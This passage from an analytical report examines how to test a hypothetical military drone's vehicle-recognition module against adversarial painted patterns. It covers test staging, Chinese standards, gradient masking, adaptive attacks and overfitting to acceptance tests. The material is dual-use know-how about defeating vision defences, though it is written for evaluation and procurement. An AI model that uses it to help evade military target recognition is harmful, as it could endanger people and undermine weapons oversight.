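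For the drone, the test master plan could define a trial as one flight against one painted vehicle, and change the position, background and time of day for each trial. Thirty trials per pattern with no more than two misses would support the 80 per cent minimum at 95 per cent confidence. A module with a true rate of 90 per cent would still fail this test about 59 per cent of the time, so the contractor would have good reason to ask for more flights.

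## Dividing the tests between laboratory, range and service

If the range can manage eight flights a day, 30 flights for each of four patterns take 15 days, and bad weather adds more. Many of the tester's questions about the hypothetical drone's recognition module don't need an aircraft. It makes sense for the tester to answer each question with the test that needs the fewest resources and save the flights for questions that only flying can answer.

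### One module from stored pictures to service

The plan in the table, like the drone, is hypothetical, and its numbers are placeholders. Testing on stored data, on hardware and on the range is part of the performance test, which leads to status qualification.

| Step | Question | Possible attacks | Affordable trials | Evidence to record | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Which changes within the attack budget make the model fail? | Calculated pixel changes; patterns drawn onto pictures | 200 patterns on 5,000 pictures | Model version, attack settings, result for each picture | Correct the model or choose patterns to take further |
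| Real hardware with simulated signals | Does the delivered build give the same results, fast enough? | Altered video, fed to the processor or shown to the camera | 20 patterns, 50 clips each | Build number, output for each frame, processing time | Whether to start flying |
| Range | Does a printed pattern deceive the module in flight? | Painted vehicles | Four patterns, 30 flights each | True positions, distance, light, video, photographs of the paint | Status qualification |
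| Operational test | Can a unit still do its job against an opponent who uses patterns as he likes? | Patterns combined with nets, smoke, decoys and jamming | 40 vehicles in one exercise | What the crew saw, reported and did | Fielding finalisation |
| In-service checks | Have the module, its surroundings or the opponent changed? | Patterns seen in the field; new attacks on stored video | A few flights a year, plus stored data | Software versions, missed vehicles, incidents | Keep, restrict, roll back or retest |

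A computer that handles 100 pictures a second can try 200 patterns on each of 5,000 pictures, a million trials in all, in under three hours. For white-box attacks, the official test institution also needs the model's weights and the code that prepares each picture, so the contract must require the contractor to supply them. A poor result on stored data shouldn't be enough to reject the module, because a pattern that works on a stored picture may not survive printing. But it gives the contractor a chance to correct the model before anyone pays for flights.

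Real hardware has problems that a laboratory copy of the model doesn't. The drone's processor runs a pruned network and may drop frames when it is busy. If the contractor adds a filter against suspicious patterns, the score per frame may improve, but the module might slow from 20 frames a second to eight. A vehicle visible between trees for half a second would then appear in four frames instead of ten. Testers can feed altered video straight into the processor, which leaves out the camera, or show it to the camera on a screen, which adds the screen's limits on brightness and sharpness. Doing both with a few clips would show how much difference the camera makes.

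Range tests have too few flights to cover every combination of conditions. Distance, height, the angle of the sun and the direction the vehicle faces, at five levels each, make 625 combinations. *Design Technology of Test Profile for UAV Missile Fire Control* deals with a similar problem for drones that carry air-to-air missiles, where the conditions include the target's bearing, approach angle, relative speed and relative height. The engineers used a uniform design, a table that spreads a small number of tests evenly over the possible combinations, and tested it in simulation. With 30 drone flights, each condition's five levels could appear six times each.

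Spreading flights evenly across conditions suits an accuracy test, in which nobody chooses the conditions to make the system fail. When an opponent can choose them, the average result can hide a serious weakness, such as a pattern that deceives the module only when the sun is low. The institution should search for such conditions using stored data and hardware, add flights in the worst of them and report those flights separately. It should also fly one pattern that looked weak in the laboratory. If that pattern deceives the module in flight, the laboratory's ranking is unreliable and may have left out other dangerous patterns.

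In the operational test, the opposing force decides where to park, when to move and which vehicles to paint. This makes the test more realistic but makes a missed vehicle harder to explain, since smoke or a tired operator could be the cause. Including both painted and plain vehicles in the column helps isolate the effect of the paint. If the unit finds 18 of 20 plain vehicles and 11 of 20 painted ones on the same routes, the paint is the most likely reason for the difference, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about three times in a hundred. The test is too small and too varied to measure robust accuracy precisely, but it can show whether the crew notices the problem and works around it, for instance by flying past again from another side.

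Once the drone is in service, evaluators rarely learn about vehicles it missed. They can compare its reports with those of other sensors, review stored video when a vehicle is found later, and fly it past painted vehicles during ordinary training.

### Where the published procedures include an attacker

Clause 15 of CICC's reliability standard, T/CICC 35012-2025, divides a system's life into seven stages: concept, design and development, verification and validation, deployment, operation, re-evaluation and retirement. Two later CICC standards deal with groups of drones, driverless vehicles and unmanned boats. *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems: Verification testing* (T/CICC 02008-2025) covers how to test them, and its companion part, *Effectiveness evaluation* (T/CICC 02007-2025), covers how to score them.

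Both took effect on 29 September 2025 and are voluntary. The Chinese Flight Test Establishment and an agricultural company from Qiandao Lake helped draft the testing standard. The standard cites national rules for small civil drones, but some of its tests are plainly military, such as those for inferring an enemy's intentions.

| Procedure | Sequence | Manipulation of a model's inputs | General opposition or interference |
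|---|---|---|---|
| CICC, reliability (35012) | Seven life-cycle stages | Detection of adversarial inputs in operation; attack tests elsewhere in the standard | Noise, weather, delays and failed sensors |
| CICC, verification testing (02008) | Digital simulation, real hardware in a simulation, physical test | None | Jamming, faults, network attacks, enemies who disguise their intentions |
| CICC, effectiveness evaluation (02007) | Scores, weights and grades | None | Threat warnings, tampered data, damaged networks |
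| Liang and colleagues | Indicators, data, simulation, operational trials | A search for samples that make an algorithm fail, with no attack method | Enemy intrusion; deliberate removal of drones from a network |

Clause 15 mentions adversarial inputs only in the operation stage, after the system has entered service. The verification stage uses only the broader term "robustness" (鲁棒性), so a drafter who wants attacks tested at that stage must explicitly include the tests from clause 11.

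The order of the stages can also leave a compressed model's robustness untested. Developers check robustness during verification, then compress the model during deployment for the equipment it will run on. For the tests after compression, the standard lists function, performance, gradual release and rollback to an earlier version, but not robustness. Elsewhere in the standard, CICC requires developers to check that a compressed model stays above its acceptance threshold, but this check covers robustness only if the threshold includes accuracy under attack. For the drone, the institution avoids the problem by testing the delivered build.

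CICC suggests hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which real equipment receives simulated signals, for noise, poor light, bad weather and slow communications, but not for adversarial attacks. A contractor could therefore follow the standard without running an adversarial image through the real processor in the laboratory.

The procedure in T/CICC 02008-2025 is closer to the illustrative sequence. Testers start with digital simulation, then connect real hardware to the simulation, and finally test outdoors. At each step they prepare and check the equipment, run the test, collect and analyse the data, write a report and hold a review. The system has to pass the review before moving to the next step, but the standard sets no criterion for passing.

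The outdoor tests cover at least clear weather by day, rain at dusk and fog at night, along with lost satellite navigation and communication delays of up to two seconds. Testers may jam radio links, block a satellite antenna or disconnect a sensor. They also judge how well the system recognises an enemy's intentions, including disguised ones, but this tests its reasoning about behaviour, and testers do not alter a target's appearance to fool the recognition model.

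Adding such a test would take little new equipment. In the hardware step, CICC's testers already feed simulated sensor data into the real processing unit, and they could feed it attacked data in the same way. Outdoors, they already set out standard targets whose true positions they know, and they could paint some of them. The drone would need a larger site than the minimum of two by two kilometres with a ceiling of 500 metres. The longest diagonal of that space is about 2.9 kilometres, just short of the three kilometres in the drone's requirement.

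The instructions for recording results need correcting first. The recognition rate is the number of targets the system recognised correctly divided by the number actually present. In CICC's table, however, the instruction for correctly recognised targets is to record the number present, and the instruction for targets present is to record the number of missions completed. These look like copying errors. A tester who followed them literally would divide targets by missions, which doesn't measure recognition.

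T/CICC 02007-2025 is more useful for its formulas than for its thresholds. CICC gives 0.8 as an example of a minimum for two scores, one for judging threat levels and the other for warnings, and 200 milliseconds as an example of a maximum delay. It describes the minimum for threat levels as a usual threshold for putting a system into combat. But both scores leave out threats that the system never noticed. The warning score, for instance, is

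$$P_{\text{warn}} = \frac{\text{warnings that proved true}}{\text{all warnings given}}$$

If an enemy moves 50 vehicles and paint hides 45 of them, a system that gives five correct warnings scores 100 per cent. Its detection rate, the share of targets that the system finds, would be 10 per cent, but CICC suggests no minimum for it.

Intrusion tolerance is the share of transmitted data that stays valid while someone attacks the network. This score does not measure resistance to adversarial attacks, such as painting a truck so that the module misses it. A picture of the painted truck reaches the module intact, so the system can score 100 per cent even if the attack succeeds.

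CICC combines the scores into one index and sorts systems into three grades, with the top grade starting at 0.75. The weighting is partly based on entropy, so a score counts for more if it varies more between the systems under evaluation. If every system did equally badly under attack, a robustness score would get an entropy weight of zero. Experts also rank the scores by importance, but the formula lets a score with no entropy weight count only if they rank it first in its group. A buyer can't use such an index to tell whether any of the systems is good enough, since it gives most weight to scores that differ between systems.

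Liang and colleagues included no hardware step in their sequence, which goes from simulation under extreme conditions to operational trials. Their work on drone networks does suggest a way to connect cheap tests with expensive ones. They gave each drone a share $S_i$ of the network's total influence and calculated

$$D = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \ln S_i$$

The score is highest when all drones are equally influential, reaching about 4.61 for 100 drones. The two networks tested scored 4.4094 and 4.4863. In a simulation that removed the most influential drones, the network with the higher score kept more drones connected. Two networks are too few to prove that the score works, but robustness testers could use the same method by ranking several modules on stored data and checking whether the order is the same in hardware and flight tests.

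### How testers already set up an opponent

Missile and electronic-warfare testers have long had to include an opponent in their trials. In *Research on the Test Evaluation System for Radar-Guided Air-to-Air Missiles*, Jiang and Liu (2025) proposed ways to test missiles against towed decoys, small transmitters that an aircraft pulls on a cable. They write that these decoys greatly reduce the missiles' hit rate. The missile's radar receives signals from two nearby points, the aircraft and the decoy, and can follow the wrong direction.

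In an invented example, a decoy is towed 100 metres behind an aircraft and a missile approaches from the side. At a distance of ten kilometres, the decoy and the aircraft are only about 0.6 degrees apart. A radar beam five degrees wide can't separate them by direction until the missile is about 1.1 kilometres away, which leaves little more than a second to turn at 1,000 metres a second. If the missile approaches from directly behind, the two line up and direction doesn't help. "Works against towed decoys" is therefore as vague as "has good adversarial robustness". A tester has to specify the length of the cable, the power of the decoy and the angle of approach, just as the drone's test has to specify the size of the pattern and the side from which the camera sees it.

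*Condition Setting and Result Evaluation of Air-to-Air Missile Combat Test* (Wang and Yuan, 2025) describes a way to weigh the results. The two engineers, from the China Airborne Missile Academy in Luoyang, set assessment points for the operational test and then weighted the missile's effectiveness (how well it does its job) and suitability (how well a unit can use and maintain it). They derived the weights using quality function deployment, a manufacturing method that uses a matrix to connect what users need with what engineers can measure. Experts give their judgements as "fuzzy" numbers, so they can rate a need as about seven but somewhere between five and nine. Wang and Yuan tried the procedure on an advanced foreign medium-range missile.

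Distinguishing effectiveness from suitability would help in testing the drone. A defence that flags every doubtful vehicle might improve detection under attack but give the crew so many alarms that they stop looking at them. Weights can also help testers decide which conditions to give the most flights.

Wang's 2019 article on foreign electronic-warfare tests describes how American testers replaced "test, adjust, test" with "predict, test, evaluate", using models to predict a result before they run the real trial. Robustness testers could likewise write down the detection rate they expect for each pattern before the first flight. If they expect 85 per cent and get 60, they know that the earlier steps missed something.

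The same article describes a "shift left" in American testing since 2012, which puts equipment into partly realistic conditions early in development and lets operators judge it. For the drone, soldiers who play the enemy in exercises could suggest patterns while testing still uses stored pictures, because they know what a crew can paint in an hour and what will wash off in the rain.

Wang also recommended research into combining indoor and outdoor results in one overall evaluation. For adversarial robustness, simply pooling them would be a mistake. If a module gets 4,500 of 5,000 stored pictures right under attack but finds the vehicle in only 15 of 30 flights, its pooled score is 4,515 out of 5,030, or about 90 per cent, which barely reflects the flights. Testers should report the result of each step separately and use the flight results to judge whether the module meets a requirement about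 painted vehicles.

Aircraft designers sometimes fly new software on a stand-in aircraft before the intended one is ready. *Recent Progress of AI-Based Intelligent Air-Confrontation Technology Test and Verification Framework* (2025), a review from the Chinese Flight Test Establishment and Northwestern Polytechnical University, describes the American X-62A, a converted F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and run different AI programs. The review proposes ground checks before flight tests, but argues that simulation can replace only some of the flying. It also notes that some algorithms lack robustness in complex electromagnetic conditions and extreme weather. A small commercial drone with the right camera and processor could similarly stand in for the military drone in tests of the recognition module. The institution could then try printed patterns months before the military drone is ready,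 though the final flights still have to use the military drone.

Wang points to wars as a source of evidence from real opponents. The United States sent evaluators to Afghanistan and Iraq to assess equipment in use, and Russia took systems still under development to Syria. China has fought no recent wars, so its testers depend more on opposing forces in exercises and on intelligence about how other armies paint their equipment, what they tow and what signals they transmit.

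### What should reopen qualification

The illustrative clause for the drone invalidates the test result after any change to the model, its compression or the camera. This is safe but incomplete, because the clause doesn't specify how much testing the institution has to repeat, and it doesn't cover the case in which only the opponent changes.

CICC requires re-evaluation at intervals or after a shift in the data, a fall in performance or a change in the operating setting. Developers then analyse the new data, check robustness again, retrain the model if necessary and record the new version. CICC doesn't list a new kind of attack as a reason for re-evaluation, although it could count as a change of setting on a broad reading.

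Automatic monitoring is unlikely to fill that gap. To decide when to retrain a model or return to an earlier version, CICC suggests watching its recent error rate, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, shifts in its inputs and its delays. Suppose a painted truck appears in 100 of the 10,000 frames the drone records on a flight. The other frames look normal, so the truck barely changes an average over the flight. The error rate doesn't help either, because nobody knows the drone missed the truck.

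CICC also requires developers to set alarm thresholds and automatic responses, and lists retraining as one option. A weapon shouldn't retrain itself in this way, because the new model would not have passed any official test, and an enemy who knew about the retraining could influence what the drone learns by showing it misleading vehicles.

A more useful rule would match the retest to the change:

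| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained model on the same camera and processor | All attacks on stored data, the hardware step and a short set of flights |
| New compression or processor | All attacks on the compressed model and the hardware step; flights if the results differ |
| New camera or lens | The hardware step with the new camera, then the full range test |
| New region or season, such as snow | Stored pictures from the new setting, then flights there |
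| New opponent method | The new attack at every step, on the version already in service |
| Return to an earlier version | Every attack that testers have added since that version passed |

A new camera needs the full test on the range even if the model stays the same, because the camera's colours, sharpness and noise affect how a printed pattern appears in the image. A sharper camera could make the drone more vulnerable by picking up fine details of a pattern that the old camera blurred.

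CICC requires developers to keep at least one stable earlier version ready to return to, which is sensible if an update crashes. But if the developers made the update because the enemy had found a pattern that worked against the earlier version, that version is still vulnerable to the pattern, even though it has already passed its tests.

When the opponent changes his method, the drone's test report is still accurate but no longer justifies relying on the drone. Intelligence staff, as well as the contractor and the procurement office, should therefore be able to request a retest. If the module fails against the new pattern, the command could restrict the drone to certain missions or have a person check its video until an update is ready.

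### A full retest or a regression set

Developers of ordinary software rarely repeat every test after a small change. They can often trace which parts of a program the change affects and choose tests accordingly from a regression set, a collection of earlier tests kept to check that what used to work still does. But retraining a neural network may change all its weights at once, so nobody can say in advance which pictures or patterns the network will handle differently. This is the best argument for repeating the full test after every update.

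The best argument against repeating the full flight tests after every update is the time they would take. With six updates a year and 15 days of flying for each, the drone would occupy the range for 90 days a year. The contractor would also have a reason to hold back small improvements, including some that make the module harder to deceive. A regression set of five flights per pattern would take only two and a half days.

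Five flights can reliably reveal only large failures. Suppose an update cuts the detection rate for one pattern from 90 to 60 per cent, and the institution raises an alarm if the drone misses the vehicle at least twice in five flights. The institution would overlook the drop about a third of the time. The regression set therefore has to rely mainly on stored data and hardware, where many more trials are practical.

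An attacked picture stored from last year's test contains changes calculated for last year's model. A new model may handle that picture correctly and still fail when the attacker calculates new changes for it. The institution should therefore keep the attack software and settings as well as the old pictures, and run the attack again on every new version. CICC recommends regression tests when a model continues learning, but these tests check whether it can still do earlier tasks, and a model that still recognises every type of vehicle can have become easier to deceive.

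Testers should also compare the old and new versions picture by picture. If both get 1,700 of 2,000 attacked pictures right, robust accuracy stays at 85 per cent. But the new version may fail on 120 pictures that the old one got right and make up for them by getting 120 others right. If 90 of those 120 failures are pictures of the same missile launcher, the update has created a serious weakness that the average does not show.

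CICC suggests a similar comparison in service, with the new model running on live data alongside the old one. On the drone, the new version could process the video without showing the crew its results. Evaluators would then examine the cases where the two versions disagree, but this would not reveal vehicles that both missed.

Testers should compare each new version with the last one that passed the full test, as well as with the version just before it. If each update may score one percentage point lower than its predecessor, ten updates can take the module from 88 to 78 per cent, below its 80 per cent minimum, without any of them failing that comparison.

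The better policy is to use the regression set for routine updates and repeat the full test once a year, after any change of camera, and whenever the regression set gives an unexplained result. The institution should replace some of the patterns each time so the contractor can't train the module on the whole set. With one full test and five regression sets a year, the drone would need about 28 days on the range instead of 90.

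Even this policy would be hard to follow in wartime, because an enemy can repaint its vehicles overnight. A commander might then accept an update after only the stored-data and hardware steps, which take days, and require the crew to confirm every target until the test flights are complete. The test master plan should specify in peacetime who may permit this and when the permission expires.

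## How a system can pass without being robust

A test under attack shows only how a module handled the attacks in that test. The hypothetical drone's module could pass every step of its test plan and still miss most painted vehicles in a war, if the enemy used a pattern that the testers hadn't tried.

### A known attack and an adapted one

This example and its figures are invented. The contractor learns that the testers use a pattern full of sharp edges, and adds a filter that blurs such edges before the picture reaches the recognition network. The module then finds 85 per cent of 1,000 vehicles that carry the pattern, above the 80 per cent minimum. An attack team studies the filter and designs a smooth pattern that covers the same one-fifth of each vehicle's surface. When the same vehicles carry the smooth pattern, the module finds only 40 per cent of them.

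The smooth pattern is an adaptive attack, one that the attacker designs with full knowledge of the defence. The result against it should decide acceptance, because both patterns are within the attack budget and the enemy can use whichever works better. The first test showed only that the module's robust accuracy is no higher than 85 per cent, and the second shows that it is no higher than 40. For the module to find 80 per cent of vehicles on average, the enemy would have to keep using the old pattern on a share $q$ of them:

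$$0.85q + 0.40(1-q) \ge 0.80 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad q \ge 0.89$$

Nothing in a contract can make him do that.

The lower result shouldn't count against the module if the attack team exceeded the attack budget, for example by covering half of each vehicle. The contractor could also object that the illustrative clause gives the enemy only "a copy of the model", which needn't include the filter. "A copy of the delivered software build" would be safer wording.

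*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences against 13 patch attacks on networks that detect pedestrians. One of the defences, LGS, is a filter of this kind, which smooths regions where pixels change sharply. The researchers, most of them at Xi'an Jiaotong University, found LGS fairly easy to bypass by making smoothness one of the goals of the patch's design.

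An American and Emirati experiment shows how much the attacker's effort matters. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) trained a YOLOv3 network to detect cars from above on 780 pictures and tested it on another 63. Their defence, also called ARMOR, blacks out the background of training pictures and puts random patches on the cars. The table gives the network's average confidence that a car is present, from 0 to 1. Users normally count anything above 0.50 as a detection.

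| Patch on the car's roof | Ordinary training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Designed for an undefended model | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Designed for the model under test | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Strongest of five further variations | Not given | 0.48 |

The defence improves on ordinary training. But the five attack variations, all by attackers who knew the defence, gave average scores from 0.48 to 0.66. The strongest, which started from a random pattern instead of an existing patch, pushed the average to 0.48, just below the usual threshold for a detection. If the researchers had stopped after their first adapted attack, they would have reported 0.62.

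### Defences that hide the gradient

Most white-box attacks follow the gradient, which measures how a model's output responds to a slight change in each pixel. Gradient masking occurs when the gradient becomes unreliable but the model is no harder to fool. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes the result as falsely high robustness.

Suppose the contractor for the invented tank classifier adds a step that rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest multiple of eight. A very small change to a pixel now almost always leaves the score unchanged. The calculated gradient is zero, so PGD has no direction to follow, and the tester records a robust accuracy of 100 per cent.

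An attacker can simply ignore the rounding when he works out which way to change each pixel. If he then makes the two-level change from the first section, and the pixels' values are spread evenly, about a quarter of the pixels cross a rounding boundary and jump by eight levels:

$$10{,}000 \times \tfrac{1}{4} \times 8 \times 0.01 = 200$$

The score falls from about 150 to about −50, as it did without the rounding. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) because the attacker replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists it among the standard ways to inspect a defence, along with averaging over many runs when the defence is random.

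Masking needn't be deliberate. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, networks for reading ballots often gave one answer a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. Limited numerical precision then turned some gradients into zeros, and a modified attack formula solved the problem. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a clearer failure in a defence that compresses and rebuilds each picture with a model called Hyperprior. The defence did well against attacks that calculated gradients through it, but failed against black-box attacks and BPDA.

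A tester can look for several signs. *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) uses a checklist that includes these:

- A single-step attack does more damage than a multi-step one.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
- Accuracy stops falling as the permitted change grows.
- An attack with no size limit still fails on some pictures.

The last sign is suspicious because an attacker with no limit could replace the tank with a picture of a truck. Researchers still use such checks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, compares white-box and black-box attacks. These signs are a reason to try a better attack, but they aren't conclusive on their own. Even the sturdier compression defence in *Keep It Real* sometimes did worse against attacks using approximate gradients than against those using true ones when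 the permitted change was large.

Zheng and colleagues found two defences, PAD and DIFFender, relatively robust to adaptive attacks. They explained that PAD's complexity and DIFFender's randomness make it hard to optimise an attack. Their finding of robustness is doubtful because gradient masking also occurs under those conditions. The two defences may be robust, or the attacks may have been too weak to show otherwise.

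Chinese reviews give testers only part of the guidance they need. Li and colleagues list gradient masking among the methods that improve robustness, without warning that the improvement may be false. They do warn that an attack designed for one model may show little about whether another can resist it, so testers have good reason to design a new attack for each defence. Sui, Wang and colleagues (2023), whose corresponding author works at the PLA's Naval Aviation University, go further in *A survey on adversarial training for robust learning*, where they define a white-box attacker as someone who knows the defence method as well as the model. They also say that the field lacks attacks strong enough to evaluate adversarial training properly.

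They rate AutoAttack the strongest attack in their comparison, with six stars against four for PGD and two for FGSM. It combines several gradient attacks with one that needs only the model's outputs. The review of automated driving calls testing with AutoAttack an unwritten rule. It is a sensible minimum test for pixel changes, but it is a fixed public package, so it can't contain an attack designed for a contractor's new filter.

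### Training on the acceptance attacks

A contractor who knows which attacks the acceptance test uses can use them for adversarial training. Sui and colleagues report that such training still does not protect satisfactorily against strong and varied attacks.

Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on a large collection of patched pictures and withheld two types of patch, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt. The table shows average precision for detecting people, a score out of 100 that falls when the detector misses people or makes false detections.

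| Defence after retraining | Five patch types in the training data | AdvCloak | AdvTshirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 71–77 | 71 | 64 |
| Adyolo | 71–79 | 22 | 38 |
| NAPGuard | 85–86 | 73 | 71 |

A buyer who tested only familiar patches would have seen almost no difference between SAC and Adyolo, but against AdvCloak they are 49 points apart. The table doesn't prove that retraining caused Adyolo's weakness, because it had scored only 18 and 8 on the withheld patches before retraining. Those patches may be stronger than the familiar ones. Testers can check this by trying both sets on a reference model trained on neither. If both sets do equal damage there, but the contractor's module handles only the familiar patches, the module has probably overfitted to them.

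Single-step training can cause a more extreme failure. Too large a step distorts the boundary between the model's classes, an effect Sui and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. The model can then withstand the full-sized step but fail against smaller ones. It could do well in CICC's fast gradient test, but a multi-step attack would reveal the weakness.

### Test data that reaches the developers

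Test pictures can also leak into development, often by accident. If engineers shuffle all the frames from a set of flights and then split them into training and test data, many test frames will show the same truck as a training frame taken a fraction of a second earlier or later. Suppose 800 of 2,000 attacked test pictures have such a near-duplicate in the training data. The module gets 98 per cent of those right and 70 per cent of the other 1,200. Its overall score is 81.2 per cent, enough to pass, but 70 per cent is a better estimate of how it will do on a new flight.

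A sharp drop in accuracy on newly collected pictures, or on test pictures with no near-duplicate in the training set, is the sign that near-duplicates inflated the test score. Dividing the data by flight, place and vehicle before training prevents most of this. Wang and colleagues took both their training and test pictures from one video feed of a single street. That is reasonable for a fixed traffic camera, but it would give little evidence of how a drone would perform over unfamiliar country.

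Developers can leak information from the test into a module without training on any of the test pictures. Sui and colleagues describe robust overfitting, in which errors on the attacked training pictures keep falling while errors on new attacked pictures begin to rise. The usual remedy is to stop training early, and engineers need pictures from outside the training set to choose when to stop. If they use the acceptance pictures for this, they have tuned the module to the test.

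### Testing only part of the system

A recognition network tested alone can perform very differently from the whole system. Zheng and colleagues found that PAD, which finds and removes suspected patches before detection, raised average precision from about 31 to 76 across 11 networks. It also took about 30 seconds per picture. A drone that records 20 frames a second would collect 600 frames in that time, so the contractor would have to leave PAD out of the aircraft, and the laboratory score would no longer apply.

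The defence can itself cause errors. When the same researchers photographed printed patches, PAD tended to mistake people for patches, and the network then gave wrong results. On the drone, a similar filter might erase an unpainted truck. An enemy could exploit this with a pattern that makes the filter remove the whole vehicle, even if the recognition network would have identified the vehicle despite the pattern.

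The score per frame also doesn't show how misses affect the tracker, which follows a vehicle from one frame to the next. Suppose the tracker drops a vehicle after ten missed frames in a row. Two patterns each cause the module to miss 30 frames out of 100, but one spreads the misses evenly and the other causes them all in a row. The module scores 70 per cent per frame against both, but only the second pattern makes the drone lose the vehicle.

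Testers can detect this failure by running the same attacked video through the bare network and the complete delivered build. If the results differ, the attack team needs to redesign its attack for the complete build, because an attack designed for the network alone may miss weaknesses in the filter or tracker.

### The loss of ordinary accuracy

Sui and colleagues write that the more robust a model is, the less accurately it classifies ordinary pictures. If adversarial training lowers accuracy by six points, a contractor whose module finds 97 per cent of plain vehicles can still meet the drone's 90 per cent minimum, but one whose module starts at 92 per cent can't.

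A defence may reduce ordinary performance only in some conditions. ARMOR's average confidence on cars without a patch was 0.92 in sharp pictures, just below the ordinary model's 0.96. With motion blur it fell to 0.65, while the ordinary model's was 0.95. ARMOR still did better than the ordinary model on blurred pictures with a printed patch. The test has to include blur because drones shake, and a buyer who checked ordinary performance only in sharp pictures would have missed most of the loss.

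The choice of score can also hide the loss. During development, Wang and colleagues tried a version whose last stage of training used only pictures with blacked-out backgrounds. Its average confidence on unpatched cars was still 0.81, but its average precision fell to 0.64 out of 1 because it falsely detected cars throughout the background. Adding ordinary pictures back into the training restored average precision to 1.00.

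### Checks before acceptance

For the drone, the official test institution would first freeze the version under test. The contractor delivers the complete build, and the institution records a hash, a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters them. The attack team starts only after the hash is recorded, and the contractor can't change the build in response to what the team finds.

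The team should receive the weights, the filter's code and an explanation of how the defence works. Without them, it would be limited to black-box attacks. Li and colleagues note that these still perform far below expectations, so a module's survival against them is weak evidence of robustness. They also expect real attackers to combine several attacks with natural noise. The withheld set should therefore include combinations, such as a pattern under dust. It should also include at least one type of pattern that the contractor has not seen in any earlier test.

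The people who attack the module shouldn't be the people who built its defence, because a developer has less reason than an outsider to keep trying after the first attack fails. It is normal for researchers to do both, as Wang and colleagues did, and the range-profile team at the Shanghai institute also attacked its own model.

The 2023 glossary already separates the official test institution from the contractor, and Wang's 2019 article on electronic warfare treated independent American test agencies as an example to follow. But neither covers attacks on trained models, and the institution may lack the skills to carry them out. It could hire a university laboratory, but would have to check whether the laboratory also designs defences for the contractor or a competitor.

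The report should give ordinary accuracy beside robust accuracy for each operating condition, and list every run, including failures. Suppose a module's true robust accuracy is 78 per cent and the test uses 200 independent attacked pictures with a pass mark of 80 per cent. The module has about a 28 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the contractor may take the test five times with new pictures and report only the best result, the chance rises to about 80 per cent. The report should also list unsuccessful attacks, because there is more reason to trust a module that withstood 20 serious attempts than one that faced a single attack, even if their scores are the same.

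### Whether secret attacks are fair

The published requirement can specify everything about the test except the patterns themselves: the budget, the score, the number of trials, the pass mark and the rules for a retest. This would address most of a contractor's objection that nobody should have to meet a standard without seeing it. The contractor also needs practice patterns made under the same budget. After a failure, the institution should give the contractor the patterns that caused it, so the contractor can confirm that they were within the limits and ask a second team to repeat the test. The retest would use new patterns.

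A harder part of the objection is that the result depends on the attack team. A skilled team with six months will probably find a better pattern than an average team with two weeks, and a contractor can't put a price on an unlimited search. The contract should therefore fix the effort as well as the budget, for example four people for six weeks with a stated amount of computing power. Competing contractors should face the same team for the same time, though the team will have to adapt its attacks to each module. If the military later decides the enemy is more capable than it assumed in the contract, it should pay for the extra work.

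Publishing the patterns would be fairer to the contractor in that every bidder could prepare for the same test. But it would also encourage contractors to train on the acceptance attacks, and Adyolo's results show that a good score against familiar patterns can reveal little about performance against unfamiliar ones. A contract can instead protect the contractor by separating payment from qualification. The buyer could pay an agreed amount for a module that meets the ordinary requirement and withstands the practice patterns, but the module would not advance until it also withstood the withheld ones.

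## Whether digital scores predict battlefield performance

The safeguards in the previous section make a test result harder to inflate, but they don't show whether a result on stored pictures also holds for real vehicles. A digital score is a robustness result that testers obtain on stored or simulated data, without the physical sensor and scene. Suppose the hypothetical drone's module finds 85 per cent of painted vehicles in stored pictures. A procurement officer might take this as support for any of these claims:

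- The test finds real defects, so a pattern that deceives the module in pictures will also deceive it in flight.
- The test ranks modules correctly, so this module will do better in flight than one that scored 75 per cent.
- The test estimates the failure rate in combat, so the module will miss about 15 per cent of painted vehicles in a war.

Testers can support the claim about defects with a few flights. Suppose 20 of 200 patterns deceive the module when tried on stored pictures. If testers print those 20 and 16 also deceive it in flight, the digital test has found 16 real defects, which the contractor can try to correct.

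These flights don't show how many defects the test missed, because nobody printed the other 180 patterns. If a tenth of those would also work in flight, there are 34 dangerous patterns, and the digital test found fewer than half. A second module with the same digital results and the same 16 confirmed defects could have 60 hidden ones. It would do much worse in flight, but the evidence so far wouldn't show this. So a test can be good at finding defects and still rank modules wrongly.

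A correct ranking doesn't give a failure rate either. If five modules find 90, 88, 86, 84 and 82 per cent of painted vehicles in pictures, and 60, 55, 50, 45 and 40 per cent in flight, the digital test has ranked them perfectly, but in flight none comes near the drone's 80 per cent minimum.

The failure rate in combat also depends on how often each situation occurs, which the enemy can influence. Suppose the module misses 10 per cent of painted vehicles at noon and 50 per cent at dusk. If nine-tenths of the stored pictures show noon and the rest show dusk, it misses 14 per cent of the vehicles in the test. An enemy who makes four-fifths of his movements at dusk and the rest at noon raises the miss rate to 42 per cent without changing his paint.

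*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides the case for trusting a system into claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. It covers command systems built on AI agents, not ordinary recognition networks, but the distinction is useful here. The 85 per cent test score is evidence for the claim that the system would miss 15 per cent of vehicles in a war. The argument connecting them has to show that the software, conditions, sampled cases and measure in the test all correspond to those in the war.

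### From a stored picture to a mission

Less of a pattern's detail reaches the model as distance grows. Suppose each pixel of the drone's camera covers ten centimetres of a vehicle at one kilometre and 30 centimetres at three. Stripes 20 centimetres wide are then two pixels across at one kilometre, but at three kilometres each pixel blends light and dark stripes into something close to grey. A pattern that works in close-up pictures can therefore fade out at longer range, unless the enemy paints wider stripes.

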